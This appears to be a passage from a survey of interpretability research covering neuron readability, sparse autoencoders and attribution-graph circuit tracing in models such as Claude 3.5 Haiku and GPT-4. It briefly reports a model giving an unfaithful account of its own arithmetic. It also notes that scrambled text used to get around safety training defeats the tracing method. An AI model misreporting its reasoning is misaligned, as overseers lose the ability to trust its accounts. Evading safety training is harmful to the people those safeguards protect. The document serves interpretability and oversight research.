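Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, support interpreting a neuron by what it does rather than by what activates it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two passages that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of when it activates does not mention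 John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That result is compatible with a neuron having many triggers, so it does not settle whether Cammarata's 90% is right. It does suggest that what activates a neuron is messier than what the neuron outputs, and the 2023 project scored explanations only on activation. The same researchers also put neurons to practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs, and these generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

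### Weak activations and combinations

Descriptions of strong activations are enough only if the weak ones matter little. Tigges and colleagues tested this in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. The strongest activations therefore account for most of the model's predictive performance, although such a small average increase in loss could still hide serious damage to some rare ability.

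The figure also leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. The researchers left that expert whole. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the test kept about 18% of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

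The same pseudonymous group repeated the test on 23 open models. In all four families of models without experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The number rose much less in some families, and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. These results appeared in the group's first post on the forum LessWrong, which measures only sparsity. The group has announced a test of the 90% figure but has not yet published one.

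Nanda's other worry is harder to dismiss when many neurons are involved. According to Hindustan Times, he fears that people may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. Facts are somewhat similar in that they also tend to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see what they were about.

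Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to read in the end. He argues that they learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each neuron someone explains limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He may well be right, but machines would have to do the reading because there are too many neurons for people to examine. At one minute per neuron, the time each graph in Caruana's hospital model would have required, a person would need almost 600 eight-hour days to look once at each of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token.

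## What do sparse autoencoders recover, and what do they leave out?

Neurons may be the wrong things to read even if machines do the reading. If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions instead, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network, which researchers train after the language model is finished, and it rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The hope is that every latent matches one concept, so that the dictionary restores the column of names that the film-review classifier had. (Many papers simply call latents "features", but it is disputed whether the model uses them as features.)

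Barez and colleagues trace the method behind sparse autoencoders to neuroscientists of the 1990s, who broke photographs into sparse combinations of simple parts and found that these parts matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

### How an autoencoder shortens an activation

Let x be the activation vector at one token, such as the residual stream halfway through the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied autoencoders to this vector in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. If every dictionary direction has length 1, their method comes down to three lines:

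fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The top line is the encoder, which computes an activation fᵢ for each latent from a list of weights eᵢ and a bias bᵢ. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent can be completely off. The decoder, on the next line, multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds the results to a constant vector c to give the reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises the loss, averaged over many tokens. The loss is the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstruction, plus a penalty on every active latent, with λ setting its strength. Fixing the length of the directions prevents training from reducing the penalty just by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

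The three arrows from the superposition example can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the activation is x = (0.3, 2.0), the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all biases are zero.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | After ReLU | Added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | (0, 2.00) |
| B | (−0.87, −0.5) | −1.26 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.87, −0.5) | −0.74 | 0 | (0, 0) |

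The reconstruction is (0, 2.0). It misses the 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09, but in exchange the reader gets a one-item list, A at strength 2.

The same activation can also be described as 2.17 of A plus 0.35 of C, which rebuilds it exactly. Whether this description or the single latent has the lower loss depends on λ, and nothing in the activation itself determines which is right. At λ = 0.05 the exact description has the lower loss (0.13 versus 0.19), and at λ = 0.5 the single latent does (1.09 versus 1.26).

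The sparsity penalty also distorts the latents that stay active. At λ = 0.5, shrinking A's activation from 2 to 1.75 lowers the loss, even though 2 fits the data better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can directly choose how many latents are active. But every token then gets exactly k latents regardless of its complexity, which Gao and colleagues concede is probably not the best allocation.

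### Putting names to latents

Training identifies each latent only by a number. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is 34M/31164353. A person or another model still has to work out what each latent responds to.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed OpenAI's method for explaining neurons. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict the latent's activations on 60 snippets of nine tokens. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. Half the snippets came from across the latent's whole range of activation strengths, which made it harder for an explanation that fitted only the strongest examples to score well.

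Latents scored much better than neurons. The human rater gave the median latent 12 out of 14 and the median neuron 0. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens each latent or neuron made more likely as the model's next word. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This result matters more than its size suggests, because the explanations were based only on what activated a latent, while the test was about the latent's effect on the model's output.

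A latent's label also has to be tested against inputs that could show it is too broad or too narrow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, describes a latent that responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python function. It responded to the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not to "turn rihgt" in English directions, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero and to adding a string to a number, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The researchers settled on errors in code as the label, but said they had not shown that the latent covered every kind of error.

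Few latents are studied closely, and automatic scores can be too generous. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high under OpenAI's 2023 method, which mostly checked whether a label covered the real activations and hardly penalized false positives. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Measuring how often a latent fails to activate when its concept is present is even harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

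### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until two teams tried it in 2024.

| Model | Latents in the dictionary | What the reconstruction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | 512 to 131,072 | 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072 |
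| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | At least 65% of the variance in the activations |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 16 million | The predictive performance of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power |

In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. By comparison, the largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 neurons per token, but that count covers every layer, while the latents describe only one.

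The percentages in the table measure different things. The 2023 figures compare the reconstruction with setting the whole layer's output to zero. Gao and colleagues note that zeroing the residual stream harms a model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By that measure, their GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2%. But when they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the same reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

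About 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7%, mainly by initializing each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

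Many of the latents in these dictionaries do not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of a random sample of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. In the one-layer model, a latent for Arabic script drew on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. These results give some support for looking at directions, but they do not refute Cammarata, because the researchers mostly judged neurons by what activates them and not by what they do.

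The large dictionaries also contained latents with less clear meanings than the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### What is missing from the dictionary

Any gap between the real activation and the reconstruction is a part of the model's state that no latent describes. A larger dictionary narrows the gap, but perhaps only to a point. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements fitted much better if they assumed an error that never goes away. In their formula for GPT-4, the part that does not depend on the size of the dictionary is

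exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where k is the number of active latents per token. For k = 32 this comes to about 0.20. If the formula holds beyond the sizes they tested, a fifth of the variation in the activations would remain unexplained at that setting, however large the dictionary became.

Gao and colleagues suggest that this residue might be noise, in which case it would matter little, but also that activations may contain other kinds of structure. Barez and colleagues list several cases in which models do not represent things as single directions, and some researchers, including Engels and colleagues, now look for features that span several dimensions. A dictionary of single directions might break such a feature into pieces or miss part of it.

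Experimenters can at least stop the residue from spoiling their results. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once, the latent and the error. The remedy is to add only the intended change to the original activation:

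x′ = x + (new fᵢ − old fᵢ)dᵢ

This makes an experiment on one latent cleaner, but it leaves the residue as mysterious as before.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss whole concepts. The Claude 3 Sonnet team looked for latents that matched the boroughs of London. They gave the model a borough's name, took the five latents most active on its last token, had the model explain each one, and asked a person whether any explanation identified that specific borough. Claude could list every borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

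*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that rare concepts were the most likely to lack their own latent. A concept had about an even chance of having one when it appeared in the training text roughly once per N tokens, where N was the number of live latents. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, an even chance would therefore require about a billion live latents. A team searching a model for rare and dangerous knowledge should expect the dictionary to miss some of it.

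A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for a "New York City" latent would then fail, and the searcher would have no obvious way of knowing which combination to look for.

### Splitting and absorption

The one-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco. In the four-million dictionary it had split into two, and in the largest into eleven more specific ones. As the dictionary for the one-layer model grew, the number of latents for base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, went from one to three to many more. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

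Even if all these labels are correct, the naming test is awkward to apply because the number of parts to name depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of very fine features and that a small dictionary usefully summarizes it, in which case nobody needs to find the correct size. That seems reasonable for browsing features, but less so for switching off "San Francisco", which requires deciding whether that means one latent or eleven.

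Absorption is a worse problem because it makes correct-looking labels wrong. Barez and colleagues, citing Chanin and colleagues, give the example of a latent for words that start with S. It may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" is active and has absorbed part of the general latent's direction.

The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" contains one unit of a "starts with S" direction and one unit of a "short" direction at right angles to it. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A top-k rule creates a similar incentive, since merging the two frees one of the k places for another latent.

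An auditor who relied on the S latent would conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short". Sampling the latent's strongest activations would not reveal the mistake, because "short" would not be among them. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their Arabic latent, which was inactive on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent was active instead.

Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies a chosen concept from the activations, and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the latent does not. This works only for concepts they have thought of. Some newer autoencoders try to prevent absorption, for example by learning nested dictionaries of several sizes at once or by linking specific latents to more general ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues list these designs but caution that their value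 depends on whether the resulting latents capture the distinction being studied.

### Would another run produce the same list?

A sparse autoencoder's weights start at random values. If its dictionary lists the model's real parts, two training runs on the same activations should find much the same latents even when their starting values differ. Barez and colleagues, drawing on work by Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half the latents recur. Latents for common concepts with clear meanings tend to recur, while those for rare concepts tend not to.

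Some latents have close counterparts in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of their Arabic latent. But Arabic script is an easy case, because its characters set it apart from nearly everything else in the data.

A label can accurately describe when a latent is active even if the latent never appears in another run. But low agreement between runs makes it doubtful that the latent is one of the parts the model computes with. The small example above had the same problem, since two different descriptions fitted one activation and the choice of λ decided between them.

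Artificial data make the problem easier to study because the experimenters know which features generated the data. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, there were 128 such features. A top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k at 20, but only 23.4% with k at 50. The choice of k therefore matters, and nobody knows the right value for GPT-4.

Researchers can train several dictionaries and trust only the latents that recur, but this takes more compute and discards many rare concepts. A more radical remedy is to retrain the language model together with its autoencoder, keeping the dictionary's directions at right angles to one another. According to Barez and colleagues, this gives each activation a unique description. But retraining changes the model, so the dictionary describes the new model and not necessarily the one people were using.

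### Readable latents in a random model

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so if its latents seem as readable as those of a trained model, readability cannot be good evidence of what the trained model learned.

In an early check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others, which the researchers could not explain, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code and similar text. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the shuffled one.

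Lamsiyah and colleagues report that when Heap and colleagues later compared trained and randomised transformers using aggregate interpretability scores, the scores were similar in several of the settings tested. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because even a random network receives different vectors for different words. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for "file" in it, and the label "the word 'file'" would be accurate and score well. An average score would not show that these latents are dull, though a person reading through them would notice.

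The naming test is not enough on its own, because a label that correctly predicts when a latent is active may describe only the input text. The latent's effect on the rest of the model is better evidence, because the autoencoder is not trained on it. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the one-layer model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This shows that the latent affects the output, but it takes further work to show that the model ordinarily uses the latent as the label suggests.

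### What sparse autoencoders are good for in 2026

Three variants of the sparse autoencoder rebuild activations more accurately than the designs they were meant to improve, using the same number of latents. Gated autoencoders use separate calculations to decide whether a latent is on and how strongly. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, below which it counts as off. Batch top-k autoencoders limit the total number of active latents across many tokens, so a complicated token can use more than a simple one. Transcoders adapt the idea to imitate what an MLP layer does. Google's Gemma Scope and the independent Llama Scope offer ready-made dictionaries for open models, so researchers no longer have to train their own.

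Barez and colleagues conclude that improving an autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy and sparsity does not reliably improve its practical performance. SAEBench, a suite that tests autoencoders on several tasks, ranks the variants differently depending on the measure. Researchers now also test the labels for latents more strictly, by checking them against near misses, having AI agents search for counterexamples, and asking whether the same label would fit unrelated latents.

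Barez and colleagues recommend more direct methods than sparse autoencoders, such as linear probes, for concepts that researchers can already name. They consider autoencoders more useful for exploration, when researchers want to find out what a model represents and have no list of concepts to start from. Gao and colleagues used such a list to evaluate their dictionaries, with 61 sets of examples for concepts such as sentiment and language. They acknowledged that this kind of test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

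Some of the most interesting latents would be unlikely to appear on a list of concepts written in advance. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found one that activates when an unexpected token interrupts a repeating pattern. It makes further interruptions more likely, but also makes the model more likely to resume the pattern right after the break. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent activates on the name of a function that adds numbers. It activates on "bar" if the code defines "bar" as addition, or if "bar" only calls another function that adds, but not if "bar" multiplies. Once someone has noticed a latent like this, they can write new examples of functions that add, train a probe on them, and study the concept without depending on the dictionary where they found it.

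## Can a model's computation be traced from input to output?

A good label for a latent describes when it is active, but it doesn't explain how the model got from a question to an answer. A latent for Texas may be active because the prompt mentions Dallas and still have no effect on the answer. The film-review classifier didn't have this problem, since every feature fed straight into the score. In a language model, a latent's effect on the answer can pass through dozens of layers. Researchers who trace these effects look for a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

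### Patching and the first circuits

The basic experiment is activation patching. As Barez and colleagues define it, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activations of some part S with reference values, and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

effect of S = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

M is a number computed from the output, such as how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. The reference values usually come from a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, so the experiment isolates the information the part carries about that difference. If the researcher uses zero or the part's average activation instead, the experiment is an ablation, which measures what the model loses without the part. Path patching replaces only what one part sends to one other part, so researchers can test a single connection.

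Some of the first circuits researchers found in language models consist of attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. A head in an early layer records in the stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token, in this case "Sally", and makes that word more likely to come next. The pair can continue any repeated sequence, even one that never occurred in training. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a 2022 paper in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

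A larger circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John", and used patching to find the heads responsible. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the attention of another group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers instead attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

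When the researchers replaced the activity of heads outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of the lead that "Mary" had over "John" in its scores. When they ablated the name movers, backup heads partly compensated for the loss. An ablation can therefore make a part look less important than it normally is.

This was a detailed account of a real behaviour, but it covered one kind of sentence in a small model, and the researchers had to work out the role of each group of heads themselves. Later methods automated the search for connections. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC, a program that works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and deletes those with little effect. The search is slow because each test requires another run of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, but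 it assumes that each effect is proportional to the size of the change.

These methods usually return a diagram of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Researchers still have to find out what each part does, and the same head may do unrelated things when the model processes other texts.

### How to make an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built diagrams called attribution graphs from smaller parts that people can often label. Each graph shows which parts influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

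A sparse autoencoder would supply labelled parts, but it describes the model's state at one point without describing how an MLP layer changes it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

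a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ the encoder, a_ℓ the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ the predicted MLP output. Each matrix D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that latents in layer k write to layer ℓ. Training works much as it does for an autoencoder.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. On a prompt asking which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each passing the concept to the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with latents in the first layer.

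Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a rather poor copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases, on a test that left out tokens that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. At every layer and token position they add an error node, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns, copying from the original model how much each token attends to each other token, and the rescaling that the transformer applies between steps.

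The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that anyone understands the computation, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder missed.

Freezing these steps makes the connections between latents simple to calculate. The influence of a source latent s on a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of all the direct routes between them. Adding up the incoming influences gives the target's score before its threshold. This is the arithmetic of the film-review table, but there is one such table for every active latent, and the weights that pass through attention hold only for this prompt.

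Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A pruning program adds up the strength of every path from each node to the output and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand. For example, three latents that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group if only the word's first letter matters.

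The finished graph is still a hypothesis, since the transcoder may have learned a different way from the original model to produce the right MLP outputs. To test it, the researchers turn a group of latents down or up in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million latents to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar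 sentences.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted a group that the researchers labelled "say Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which also promoted "say Austin". The Dallas latents also connected directly to the answer, bypassing Texas.

The researchers chose the labels and groups before running any tests on the original model. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on Texas. When "say a capital" was inhibited, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

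The best evidence for the middle step came from swapping latents. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found latents for California where the first graph had latents for Texas. When they inhibited the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The state latents must feed into a more general process for finding capitals, at least when researchers intervene on them strongly enough. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, although some needed a stronger intervention. The experiment confirms that the two-step route exists, but it does not show that the model depends on this route, because it does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much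 through the shortcut.

This account passes the tracing test in outline. It has steps with readable names, and experiments on the original model confirm the main ones. An engineer explaining one decision of a large hand-built system might not have done much better. But Lindsey and colleagues stress that the diagram greatly simplifies the graph, which is itself incomplete.

### Rhymes and sums

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the first word of the reply. They influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme at the end.

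When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have lacked the right latents for the rest, or the model may not always plan its rhyme.

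When the model added 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph contained no such procedure, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well they could predict the effect of a change to the addition circuit. Inhibiting the latents for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, inhibiting those for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against overinterpreting the first result.

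The model also uses some of these parts in text that isn't about arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to give the year. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. A linear probe would have helped only someone who already thought to look for addition in a list of references, and few people would have.

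### Where the graphs fail

These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. An experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours, but needs more time to run tests. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

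Ameisen and colleagues give several prompts that defeat the method:

| Prompt | What the graph contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt" | Connections from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" | Why the model attended to "Sally" |
| A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended | Latents that respond to the text after "(B)", leading to the answer "B" | How the model recognised 1945 as correct |
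| A request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals | Almost nothing but error nodes on the scrambled words | What led the model to refuse |

The first two failures come from freezing attention. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not how the model determined which tokens to attend to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, determining this is the whole computation, and earlier researchers had already explained it with induction heads. The new method therefore explains less about this case than the older work did. For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found three "correct answer" latents that mattered, but only through a separate investigation.

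The third failure comes from the transcoder's errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, its predictions of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of about 22%. An error node has no label and no incoming connections, so when one matters to the output, the computation can't be traced back past it. Unusual text, such as scrambled text, makes large errors more likely, and people often write unusual text when they try to get around a model's safety training.

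A graph also shows only the latents that are active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that are on by default when someone asks a question, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept those latents inactive, but the graph omits them. The team found these latents by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up Michael Batkin, which worked because they already suspected what to compare.

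Each graph describes the computation of one output token on one prompt. The transcoder's weights could in principle give a map that holds for every prompt, but millions of latents write to the same residual stream, so two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable map for two-digit addition by including only the latents active on such problems, but elsewhere they found the connections that apply across prompts rather difficult to understand.

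Latents can also be too specific for a finding about one prompt to apply to another. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Two graphs might therefore contain the same mechanism under different latents, and someone would have to recognise that it is the same.

### Attention, larger models and longer answers

Several groups have tried to trace the missing attention computation. Ameisen and colleagues suggested explaining each match between a query and a key through pairs of latents, one for the query and one for the key. For "Aunt Sally", the pair would be "the current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and several heads may each do part of the computation. Anthropic followed up on this idea later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention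 Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Draye and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, simplified attention by training an existing language model further so that each head attended to only a few tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's. The graphs became easier to analyse because fewer components lay between one latent and the next, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

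Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular models with downloadable weights, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the method to study how models handle several languages. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images, though human experts still had to work out the final circuits.

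That Gemma model is small, with about four billion parameters. Cost is one obstacle to studying larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a two-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for a nine-billion-parameter model, whose transcoder would have more latents and train on more text. Frontier AI companies can easily afford this, but many university groups cannot.

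Long answers are harder to trace. If a model writes 500 tokens and someone makes a graph for each, reading the graphs at one hour apiece would take more than 60 eight-hour days. Much of the work would overlap, as it did in the poem, where the same "rabbit" latents appeared in the graphs for "like" and for the rhyme. But modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic concedes that tracing these would require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

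Barez and colleagues point to one alternative, from Wu and Barez (2026), who adapted a version of edge attribution patching to find a circuit for a single prompt, even if the prompt is a complex question in ordinary language. This method doesn't need a transcoder, but the parts of such circuits are usually harder to interpret than latents.

### Letting models read the graphs

Grouping latents by hand takes up much of the time. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found no automatic method good enough for all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed a way to cluster the latents so that people would have less to label.

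*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) goes further and has language models label the latents and sort them into groups. The paper reports useful annotations on 15 graphs that people had already studied. It also shows how such a system might search many graphs for interesting ones, which people couldn't do by hand because each graph takes them an hour or more. But the tests involved only one model, and the program that forms the groups ignores two things human readers rely on, the position of each latent in the text and the influence of latents on one another.

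Wrong labels will also be a problem for automated readers. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled addition latents from ordinary text examples alone, they made numerous mistakes. For instance, they took the latent for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 usually came next. Addition is unusual because researchers can check a label by plotting the latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues expect worse errors with vaguer subjects such as refusals, for which no such plot exists.

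The same paper uses questions about capitals to compare graphs built from transcoder latents with graphs built from the model's own neurons. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, researchers could use neurons directly and avoid the transcoder's errors. Ameisen and colleagues agree that neurons can yield useful graphs, but in their tests transcoders did substantially better than neurons whose weak activations had been removed.

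### Do the graphs describe the real model?

Ameisen and colleagues checked more than their showcase examples. Across pairs of latents, they compared the influence in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier latent in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a good but far from exact guide to which connections matter.

They also compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1). The differences then compounded from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. Larger transcoders did not solve this and were slightly worse in some respects.

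The cross-layer design probably contributes. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph left this out. If the original model does have this repeated reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less faithful.

The tests of individual explanations are coarser than these measurements. Researchers typically changed a whole group of latents, tried several layers, reported the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether the activations of other groups rose or fell. These tests can confirm a claim like "Dallas leads to Texas", but not every connection in a graph with dozens of nodes.

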